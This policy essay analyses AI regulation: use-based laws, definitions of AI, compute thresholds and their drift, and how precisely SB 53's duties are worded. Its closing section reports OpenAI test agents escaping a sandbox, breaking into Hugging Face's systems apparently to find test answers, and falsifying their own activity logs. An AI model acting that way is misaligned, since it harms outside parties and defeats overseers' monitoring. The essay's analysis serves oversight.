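Use-based rules are much weaker against catastrophic risk. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen is already committing a serious crime, so another prohibition adds little. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect this and may themselves be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that legislators can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose system, some of which may involve activities that don't exist yet.

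Laws aimed at particular uses can also cover far more businesses than laws aimed at developers. Texas legislators considered one such bill, HB 1709, until March 2025, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count at least a dozen states with similar proposals. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on a consumer's access to things such as jobs, banking, insurance and health care. It defined a decision broadly enough to include minor steps in the process.

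Suppose an employer advertises a vacancy on social media. The site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so it arguably affects who gets the job, and the employer might have to assess the algorithm. The same could apply to an employer that drafts the job description with a language model. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that only use AI. A hospital with 2,000 employees would not have been exempt. If its staff used AI in 300 ways that arguably counted, and each assessment took ten hours, the paperwork would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work.

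Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a court might have rejected such readings as absurd, but a cautious company wouldn't wait for a ruling. It would probably send every proposed use of AI to senior management for approval. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from many people finding uses for it. Central approval could therefore reduce those benefits, and the loss wouldn't appear in any compliance budget.

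### What counts as an "AI system"

A law that imposes duties specific to AI has to define AI, and in a use-based law that definition has to apply across the whole economy. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that when a term is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires and others break it by accident.

Many legislators have borrowed their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's 2023 definition describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words and adds that the system operates with some degree of autonomy.

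Most of this definition excludes very little, because nearly all software runs on a machine and nearly any output can influence a virtual environment, if only by changing what is on a screen. The important word is "infers". The preamble to the AI Act says that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

Colorado's original AI law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), used nearly the same definition but narrowed its scope by use. Its main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". This was a decision that materially affected whether a consumer got something, or its cost or terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

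The Colorado General Assembly also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases and spam filters. The list included software that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, provided that a policy prohibited it from generating discriminatory or harmful content. But these exemptions didn't apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A system that did neither already wasn't high-risk, so the list reassured companies without changing the law's scope much.

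In May 2026 Colorado replaced this law with SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to "materially influence" consequential decisions. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes the technology as tools that process personal data and generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or classifications.

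Three ordinary tools show what these words do:

| Tool | OECD and EU | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet formula that a lender wrote to score applicants | Probably not an AI system | Probably not an AI system | Probably covered if the score materially influences the loan |
| A spam filter that learned from messages users marked as junk | An AI system | An AI system, but high-risk only if it plays a substantial part in a consequential decision | Covered only if it materially influences a consequential decision |
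| A language-model agent that ranks job applicants | An AI system | High-risk | Covered |

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a spreadsheet formula that puts income and years in the current job on the same scale, then multiplies income by 0.6 and years by 0.4. A person chose those weights, so the computer infers nothing. If the spreadsheet instead calculates the weights from last year's loans, the formula is learned from data and arguably becomes an AI system under the OECD's definition. The applicant can't see the difference and may get the same score either way. Colorado's newer wording avoids this problem because it seems to depend on what the tool does with personal data rather than how it works. In that respect, the new law may cover more technology than the one it replaced, even though it is described as narrower.

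A modern spam filter clearly infers which messages are junk, so it meets the OECD's definition of an AI system, even though few people would think to regulate it. It normally doesn't influence any important decision. But if an employer's filter deletes a job application before anyone reads it, the applicant loses the chance at the job because of a classification. A court would have to decide whether the filter was a substantial factor in the decision, or materially influenced it.

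A language-model agent meets every definition in the table, but whether it takes part in a consequential decision depends on its instructions. A manager might ask it to book a meeting room on Monday, which involves no such decision, and to rank 40 applicants on Tuesday, which does. The developer can't know which customers will use the agent for consequential decisions, and those customers may not notice that they have. A use-based law works best for tools that companies buy for one purpose, so it is less suited to general-purpose agents.

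SB 53 can use a loose definition of an AI model, also based on inference, because its compute threshold excludes nearly everything the definition covers. A spending threshold would have the same effect. A law on uses has to rely on its definition of AI and its list of decisions alone to limit what it covers.

### Colorado's revision

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI law with reservations, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the original was due to start on June 30, so the country's first broad AI law never took effect. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

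Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to fears of overregulation. The Trump administration was trying to preempt state laws, and EU institutions had agreed to delay parts of the AI Act. A bipartisan committee in Colorado then recommended the new approach. The replacement drops impact assessments and other required procedures, and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights.

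Supporters of use-based regulation could fairly say that Colorado kept the important part. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law still applies broadly to consequential decisions. Legislators cut compliance costs mainly by reducing what companies must do, and much less by reducing how many companies the law covers. That was probably sensible for a law with such a wide scope, because an impact assessment that makes sense for a bank's lending system is hard to justify for every employer with a ranking tool.

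### A new name for the old definition

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

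The order defines the new term by reference to the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Under the statute, such systems also use automated analysis to turn their inputs into models, which probably excludes the lender's hand-written formula. The spam filter meets the definition, so it now counts as Super Intelligence for federal agencies.

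Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a different meaning. Researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Giella found both the old and new terms on agencies' websites. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. In California, Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

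So far, the change from "AI" to "SI" has mostly caused trouble for people who have to match documents that use different terms. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes it as a terminology problem for companies' compliance programmes, since the legal definitions have not changed. A contractor may now see "SI" in new federal guidance and "AI" in the statute behind it, and has to know that both terms cover the same systems.

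A new legal definition would matter much more. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) calculated the deadline as November 28. No proposal seems to have become public by early December. Other measures, including Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy, borrow the existing definition by reference. If Congress amended that definition, the scope of those measures could change without anyone editing them.

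Bills about the most powerful systems have the opposite problem, because the executive order's definition of superintelligence covers almost everything that people now call AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, presumably without intending to ban tools such as spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the term for models at or near that level. A bill that followed either of them would need its own definition.

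## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

A compute threshold works as long as the most capable models are the ones that took the most operations to train. In December 2026, Anthropic published the best evidence so far that this is often not the case.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same on X and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

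The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so it is close to the total that counts under California's SB 53. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said whether the figure also includes the compute used to write synthetic training data or to train teacher models. If it excludes them, some of these models might cross 10^26 under a broader counting rule, such as the one Casper and colleagues propose.

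"Most" also leaves open which models Anthropic meant. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus used fewer. If he is right, the American threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses the ones just behind them. Some of the models it misses advanced the frontier when they came out, so this would be more than a mild failure.

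SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report on a new Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if the company has other duties under the law because it has also trained a model above that threshold. Anthropic voluntarily publishes long system cards for these smaller models, so readers have lost little so far.

Kaplan also thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research (机器之心). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. A company could therefore own an enormous number of chips and have no covered model.

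That claim is about what a developer could do. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has postponed to January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If so, Anthropic will be far above the threshold again within months. A law that covers companies only if they choose to train large models is still vulnerable, because that choice could change.

### How capable models stay below the threshold

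Critics had predicted much of this. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". At the time, only a handful of released models met even the European threshold. Hooker thought legislators were betting that future increases in scale would bring new dangers, and argued that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

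**Better algorithms.** A developer can remove duplicated or low-quality text so that a model learns as much from less data, or use a mixture of experts so that fewer parameters work on each token. One of Hooker's examples is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. The names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, but a compute threshold counts operations. Llama needs about a twenty-second as many operations per token as Falcon, but Meta trained it on roughly four times as many tokens, so its training took about a fifth of the compute. Llama is the better model and took less compute to train, but the difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in parameters.

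When companies differ in efficiency, a compute threshold can cover a less capable model and miss a more capable one. Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A start-up called Birch then finds methods six times as efficient and trains a model with 8 × 10^25. Alder would need about 4.8 × 10^26 operations to match it, so Birch has the more capable model, but the threshold covers only Alder's.

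A threshold also rewards this kind of efficiency. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that developers will use less compute to avoid scrutiny, and notes that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies already had reasons to economise. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid SB 53, and saving tens of millions of dollars is reason enough to do so.

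SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but operations spent on this stage can add much more capability than the same number spent on pretraining. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more of it fairly reliably meant a better model. OpenAI's o1 weakened that relationship in September 2024. It had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable.

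Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out five months later.

o1 also used much more computing on each question than earlier models did. Hooker had warned that thresholds ignore this "inference-time compute", which can substantially affect what a model can do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

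Running a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^7, or 6 × 10^18 operations, which is about one seventeen-millionth of 10^26. A legislature can't easily add this compute to the count, because customers decide how much to use after the developer has finished training.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies using networks of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It says these companies can imitate frontier capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost, and that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants governments to act against them, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. It also reports early evidence that new defences have cut the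 data these companies collect by around 90 to 99%, which will make distillation harder for outsiders if the result holds up.

Those defences don't stop a developer from distilling its own models. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. This is only a guess, but distillation is common, and a developer could use it to transfer many of a covered model's abilities to a family of uncovered ones.

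| Route | What changes | What SB 53 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Each operation produces more capability | All of the operations, but there are fewer of them |
| Reinforcement learning | A modest amount of extra training adds a lot of capability | The extra training |
| More computation per answer | The same model solves harder problems | Nothing |
| Distillation | A small model learns from a large one | The small model's training; the law doesn't address the teacher's |

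Training compute probably still ranks models within one company's family quite well. The larger Fable 5.2 scores above Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's index, as the scaling laws would suggest. But a statutory threshold has to work across companies with different methods and across years, where the ranking becomes unreliable.

Some evidence also casts doubt on whether larger models are riskier. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through the same later training and found that the larger ones misbehaved less in automated tests. The score for bad behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (机器之心). He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A model that behaves well can still help an attacker who gets past its safeguards, so the finding is more relevant to loss of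 control than to misuse.

### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms also change what a fixed threshold covers over time. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes C operations today will, after *t* years, take:

> C / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, is about six. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and would reach the European threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. After three years it would take about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of that threshold.

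At this rate, by January 2028, when Illinois's first audits begin, a developer could use about a sixth of the compute to reproduce the capabilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations, and would not need an audit.

The sixfold figure is quite uncertain. CNAS, a national-security think tank, earlier projected that the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, but that includes savings from cheaper chips. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler assume, chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year and algorithms for only about 2.9.

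Other evidence suggests a higher rate. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80% of AI progress. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, the trend that Epoch AI extrapolates, and accounts for the remaining 40% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms would then have to improve about tenfold a year. (A share of 80% would imply about 450-fold, which is hard to believe. Either the share is lower or compute has grown more slowly than the trend.)

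| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The rate may also have changed this year. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss could reflect better algorithms, but larger training runs or training data that more closely resembles the test would have a similar effect. Broader measures of capability didn't accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Multiplying the sixfold figure by seven would therefore be a mistake.

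There may also be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, switching to a mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Someone who measured progress on large runs would overestimate what a small developer gains.

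This makes the three-year figure the least reliable in the calculation. It holds only if methods developed for runs of 10^26 operations work about as well on runs 200 times smaller. The 15-month figure only requires them to work on runs ten times smaller, which is more plausible. Even at the threefold rate, in a little over two years a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25. The date when a fixed threshold fails is therefore uncertain by about a year.

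### How many models the thresholds will cover

Better algorithms let some capable models stay below the threshold, but bigger training budgets push many others above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would exceed it. They projected the total compute developers would use for training each year and divided it among models of different sizes, based on the pattern of earlier years.

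| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 operations | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year | |

The fixed thresholds cover a growing number of new models each year. A threshold that moves with the largest training run covers almost the same number each year, because it rises with compute budgets. Hooker had recommended a similar threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year and combined with other measures in an index of risk.

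Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar answer by a different method. It first projects the largest training run of each year from how much companies invest in hardware, how much computing a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest roughly as they have been since 2010, with a small adjustment for how many companies compete near the top. Finally, it projects the number of notable models (those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive or among the best at something) and draws that many from the distribution.

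Epoch AI's median projection is about 10 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the number grows at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it reaches about 120 by the end of 2028, which is 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Epoch AI's own scenarios for 2030 differ by much more, from 61 models in the conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, to 528 in the aggressive one.

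These projections date from spring 2025 and are hard to check against what has happened since, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI recorded 70 notable new models for 2023 but had compute figures for only 44. Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything trained from it as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear once, whereas a law may require a separate report for each. Models that companies keep to themselves don't appear. Anthropic alone disclosed three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and the latest is clearly more capable than anything it sells.

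Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the projected counts for 10^26 are too high, at least for the leading companies. If McCandlish is right that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude, some models they would place above the threshold are below it. The projections also assume that the largest runs keep growing on trend, but a company that can reach the frontier with less compute has less reason to keep up with that trend. Neither point lowers the number of covered models from companies with less efficient methods, so the threshold could cover dozens of mediocre models while missing several of the best.

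Covering 81 models by 2028 would be over-inclusive only if most of them were harmless, which the forecast can't show. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations at the end of 2028 would match one that takes 3.6 × 10^27 today, 36 times as many. That model might be far behind the best models of 2028 and still be more capable than any now on sale. Whether 81 is too many depends on whether the law is meant to cover only the leading few models or every model with a particular dangerous ability.

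### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 operations, according to 机器之心. The company argues that 10^26 misses powerful models, and its December disclosure supports this with examples from its own products. David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the lower figure on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He expects it to burden start-ups and independent developers with costs that richer companies can absorb more easily.

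Sacks may well be right about the largest training runs. His figure and Anthropic's are compatible if a few very large models used about 10^27 operations and other leading models used less than a tenth of that. But how far a model falls below the largest run is a poor guide to what it can do, because training methods are becoming more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations today would match one that took 3.6 × 10^26 two years ago, when no company had yet released a model trained with even 10^26. At the slower rate of threefold a year, it would still match one that took 9 × 10^25, which is close to the threshold American legislators had chosen.

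This gives anyone who thought 10^26 was a sensible threshold in 2024 a reason to accept something close to 10^25 now. It doesn't prove that models at that level are dangerous. The best models of late 2024 didn't cause a catastrophe, and 10^26 never had a strong technical basis.

Sacks's point about start-ups is much stronger against a threshold that applies to every developer. Heim and Koessler's figures imply that 10^25 operations would now cost about $3.5 million, which plenty of start-ups can raise. But Anthropic's version would apply only to large developers. If "large" keeps its meaning in SB 53, the rules would cover a company only if it had both a model above 10^25 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Birch, which used 8 × 10^25 operations but has little revenue, would have no obligations. It could still be harmed indirectly, for instance if a larger company delayed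 or withdrew a model that Birch builds on.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 might add fewer models than one would expect from a tenfold change. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, it would roughly double the number of covered models at the end of 2028. The revenue condition would then exclude many of the added models, and some of the rest would belong to companies the law already covers.

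Several facts would help a great deal to settle this, and companies hold most of them. The most useful would be the training compute of every leading model released in 2026, calculated by the same rule. Anthropic has said that most of its models are below 10^26 but hasn't published a figure for each. If most used 8 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover them, and there would be little need to lower it to 10^25. If many used 2 × 10^25, the lower threshold would be necessary, and it would already be close to missing them.

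Someone would also have to test models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations for the abilities the laws are meant to address, with generous budgets for each attempt. If models in that range give real help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, then 10^26 is too high, no matter how much compute the largest training runs use. If only the very largest models do, Sacks has a good case for leaving the threshold alone.

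The burden on small companies depends on how many developers in that range have less than $500 million in revenue, and on what the duties would cost them. Forecasts of model counts don't show the number of developers, since one company may account for ten models. The burden also depends on whether the final text covers only developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests. If meeting either test were enough, Sacks would be right about start-ups.

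On the public evidence so far, Anthropic has the better argument, provided that the revenue condition stays and the duties remain mostly disclosure. A mistake would then mean some unnecessary paperwork for a few rich companies, whereas the present threshold already misses models that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 would still miss some models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which falls just below it under the European counting rule. And if efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for about 15 months of progress, after which legislators would face the same dispute over 10^24.

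## How precisely the duties should be written

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. SB 53 covers OpenAI, but California officials concluded that the law did not require the company to report the incident. The law's reporting duty was too narrow to include it.

### Four wordings of one duty

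Suppose a legislature wants to stop models under test from getting into other people's computers. It could write a detailed rule:

> A developer shall test a model's hacking ability only on computers with no direct or indirect connection to the internet.

It could write a standard:

> A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent a model under test from harming anyone outside the company.

It could leave the content to the company, as SB 53 does:

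> A developer shall publish its procedures for containing models under test, and follow them.

Or it could leave the content to a public body:

> A developer shall contain models under test as the state testing office's current standard requires.

| Wording | Cost of complying | What a court could enforce | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | Little legal advice, but wasted engineering if the rule fits badly | Whether the computers had a connection | Badly, until someone amends it |
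| Reasonable care | A lot of legal advice, and some excess caution | Whether the precautions were good enough, usually after an injury | Well, since courts can look at current knowledge |
| The company's own framework | Low for companies that already have one | Whether the company did what it wrote | As well as the company wants it to |
| A public body's standard | Depends on the standard, plus the cost of the body's staff | Whether the company met the version then in force | Depends on how often the body revises it |

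The detailed rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can trace the network connections. But if useful tests in 2028 need a live connection, developers will have to break the rule or give up the tests. The rule also does nothing about a model that causes harm during a test of some other ability.

A duty of reasonable care adapts better than a detailed rule, and developers can't lower the standard by all being careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A court could similarly find that no AI company contains its tests carefully enough. However, courts mostly decide such cases after an injury and a lawsuit, so the first defendant learns too late what reasonable care required.

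Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called the third approach "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article. They thought it suited industries where firms differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure results, which describes frontier AI fairly well. Its weakness is that vague promises are hard to break. Suppose Alder's framework promises two independent monitors for every dangerous test, and a rival's promises "containment appropriate to the risk". If both companies run the same test with one monitor and a model escapes from each, Alder has broken the law and its rival probably hasn't.

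SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a company's framework must address, but no clause requires the company to keep the risk below any level. A court can evaluate whether the company followed its own framework. Brookings is more favourable, but goes too far in describing the catastrophic-risk standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

SB 53 makes little use of public standards. A framework must describe how the company "approaches" incorporating national and international standards, so a company could probably comply by explaining why it follows none. The law gives outside rules more force in incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting regime at least as strict as California's, and a developer that chooses to follow it breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal requirements. Governor Newsom's November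 2026 recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

### When a precise rule is worth writing

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the standard economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each company, and later each court, has to work out what it requires. A rule is therefore a better investment when the same question comes up often:

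> break-even number of decisions = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving on each decision

Suppose a rule on test environments costs $3 million to research and write, and a standard costs $200,000. Applying the rule costs a developer $10,000 per decision, while working out what the standard requires costs $150,000 in legal and technical advice. The rule costs $2.8 million more to write and saves $140,000 per decision, so it pays for itself after 20 decisions.

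If five developers each face the decision three times a year, they will reach 20 decisions in 16 months. A rule that lasts three years saves $3.5 million overall, but one that goes out of date after a year loses $700,000. Fast technical change therefore weakens the case for a rule, even one that is sensible when it passes.

The calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which could be far larger than any of these sums. It also assumes that people can find out what a standard requires. Courts usually clarify a standard by deciding many cases, but there will probably be few about catastrophes.

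Some duties should be worded more precisely than others. Containment methods change quickly and vary between companies, so a fixed rule about them would soon be wrong. A precise rule is better suited to incident reporting. Incidents are frequent, with Newsom's office counting dozens of recent escapes from test environments by November 2026, according to Newsroom America, and it will still make sense in five years to ask whether a model entered someone else's computer. SB 53 sets a precise deadline for reporting, but its definition of what to report is much less precise.

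### The terms that decide what SB 53 requires

The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a framework must cover and which false statements the law forbids. It requires harm to "more than 50 people", so a foreseeable attack that would seriously injure exactly 50 falls outside it. The harm must also come from "a single incident", so ten attacks that each do $150 million of damage might not meet the $1 billion threshold, unless a court treated them as one. Lost share value doesn't count as damage. If a breach would cost a company $80 million to repair and take $5 billion off its market value, only the $80 million counts towards the threshold.

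The law's exclusion for public information is better drafted than it looks. The law ignores risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion therefore applies if a model's answer is also in a public textbook, but not if the only other source is another company's model. This avoids a problem with outcome thresholds based on what a model "uniquely" enables, under which releasing one dangerous model exempts every later model that enables the same outcome.

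The definition of "critical safety incident" is narrower still, because most of it requires harm that has already happened:

| Type of incident | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changes or copies them | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results, on the natural reading at the scale of the definition above |
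| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Under California's SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to tell the state until the theft hurts someone, even if the thief is a foreign government and the model is the best in the world. The bill was broader before late amendments limited some types of incident to those that result in harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

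The harm requirement also weakens the law's emergency provision. A developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". But three of the four types of incident don't qualify until harm has occurred, so the 24-hour duty applies mainly to deception, or to the risk of further injuries after the first. For example, this clause doesn't require a developer to warn anyone if it knows thieves are about to use its stolen model in an attack.

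The whistleblower chapter's definition is slightly wider. It covers any foundation model and includes access to weights that damages only property. An employee can therefore be responsible for managing incidents that the employer doesn't have to report.

The third important term, "substantially modified", determines when a developer must publish a new report on a model it has already released. The California Legislature didn't define it. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to count, so each large developer writes its own test. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report in the same cases but doesn't have to write a framework, so it has no definition to follow.

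Suppose a company updates a model every week, and each update raises its success rate on a dangerous task by one percentage point. If its framework counts only jumps of ten points between versions, the rate can climb from 10% to 60% in a year without a new report. The statute could require comparison with the last version the company reported on:

> A model is substantially modified when, compared with the version last reported on, it crosses a capability threshold in the developer's framework or requires different safeguards under that framework.

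This wording would catch gradual change without using a fixed percentage of training compute, the test the European Commission uses to decide when another company's modification makes a new model. It would still depend on the thresholds the company chose. Because the reporting duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, a model that stays inside the company would never need a report, however much it changed.

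### Which part of the law failed

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they reasoned that the answers to the test might be there, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. About 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 took part in the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The agents ran on more than one model, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release.

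Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He didn't specify which threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every security breach. That suggests the office ruled the incident out because of its type rather than the size of the model.

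The harm requirement clearly wasn't met for three of the four types, because nobody has reported a death, an injury, or damage close to $1 billion.

The fourth type, deception, requires no injury, and OpenAI has a weaker case for not reporting under it. METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The law's exclusion for tests appears only in this category and covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED describes the exclusion too broadly when it writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running.

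The remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without human direction could easily demonstrate such an increase. A cautious lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the damage was limited and that the company had switched off safeguards that customers' models would have. The statute has no test for deciding between these positions, and the developer makes the first judgment. The deception category should probably have applied, but the state evidently disagreed.

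The compute threshold may also have excluded the incident. SB 53 requires reports only on incidents involving a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that public data don't show whether the internal model mainly responsible was above that threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which would be enough if Sol is above the threshold, but the public record doesn't seem to show that either.

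The incident certainly did not meet the harm requirement, and the model may or may not have met the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic wants, would not have been enough on its own, because three categories would still have required an injury. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is uncertain, because the bill also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

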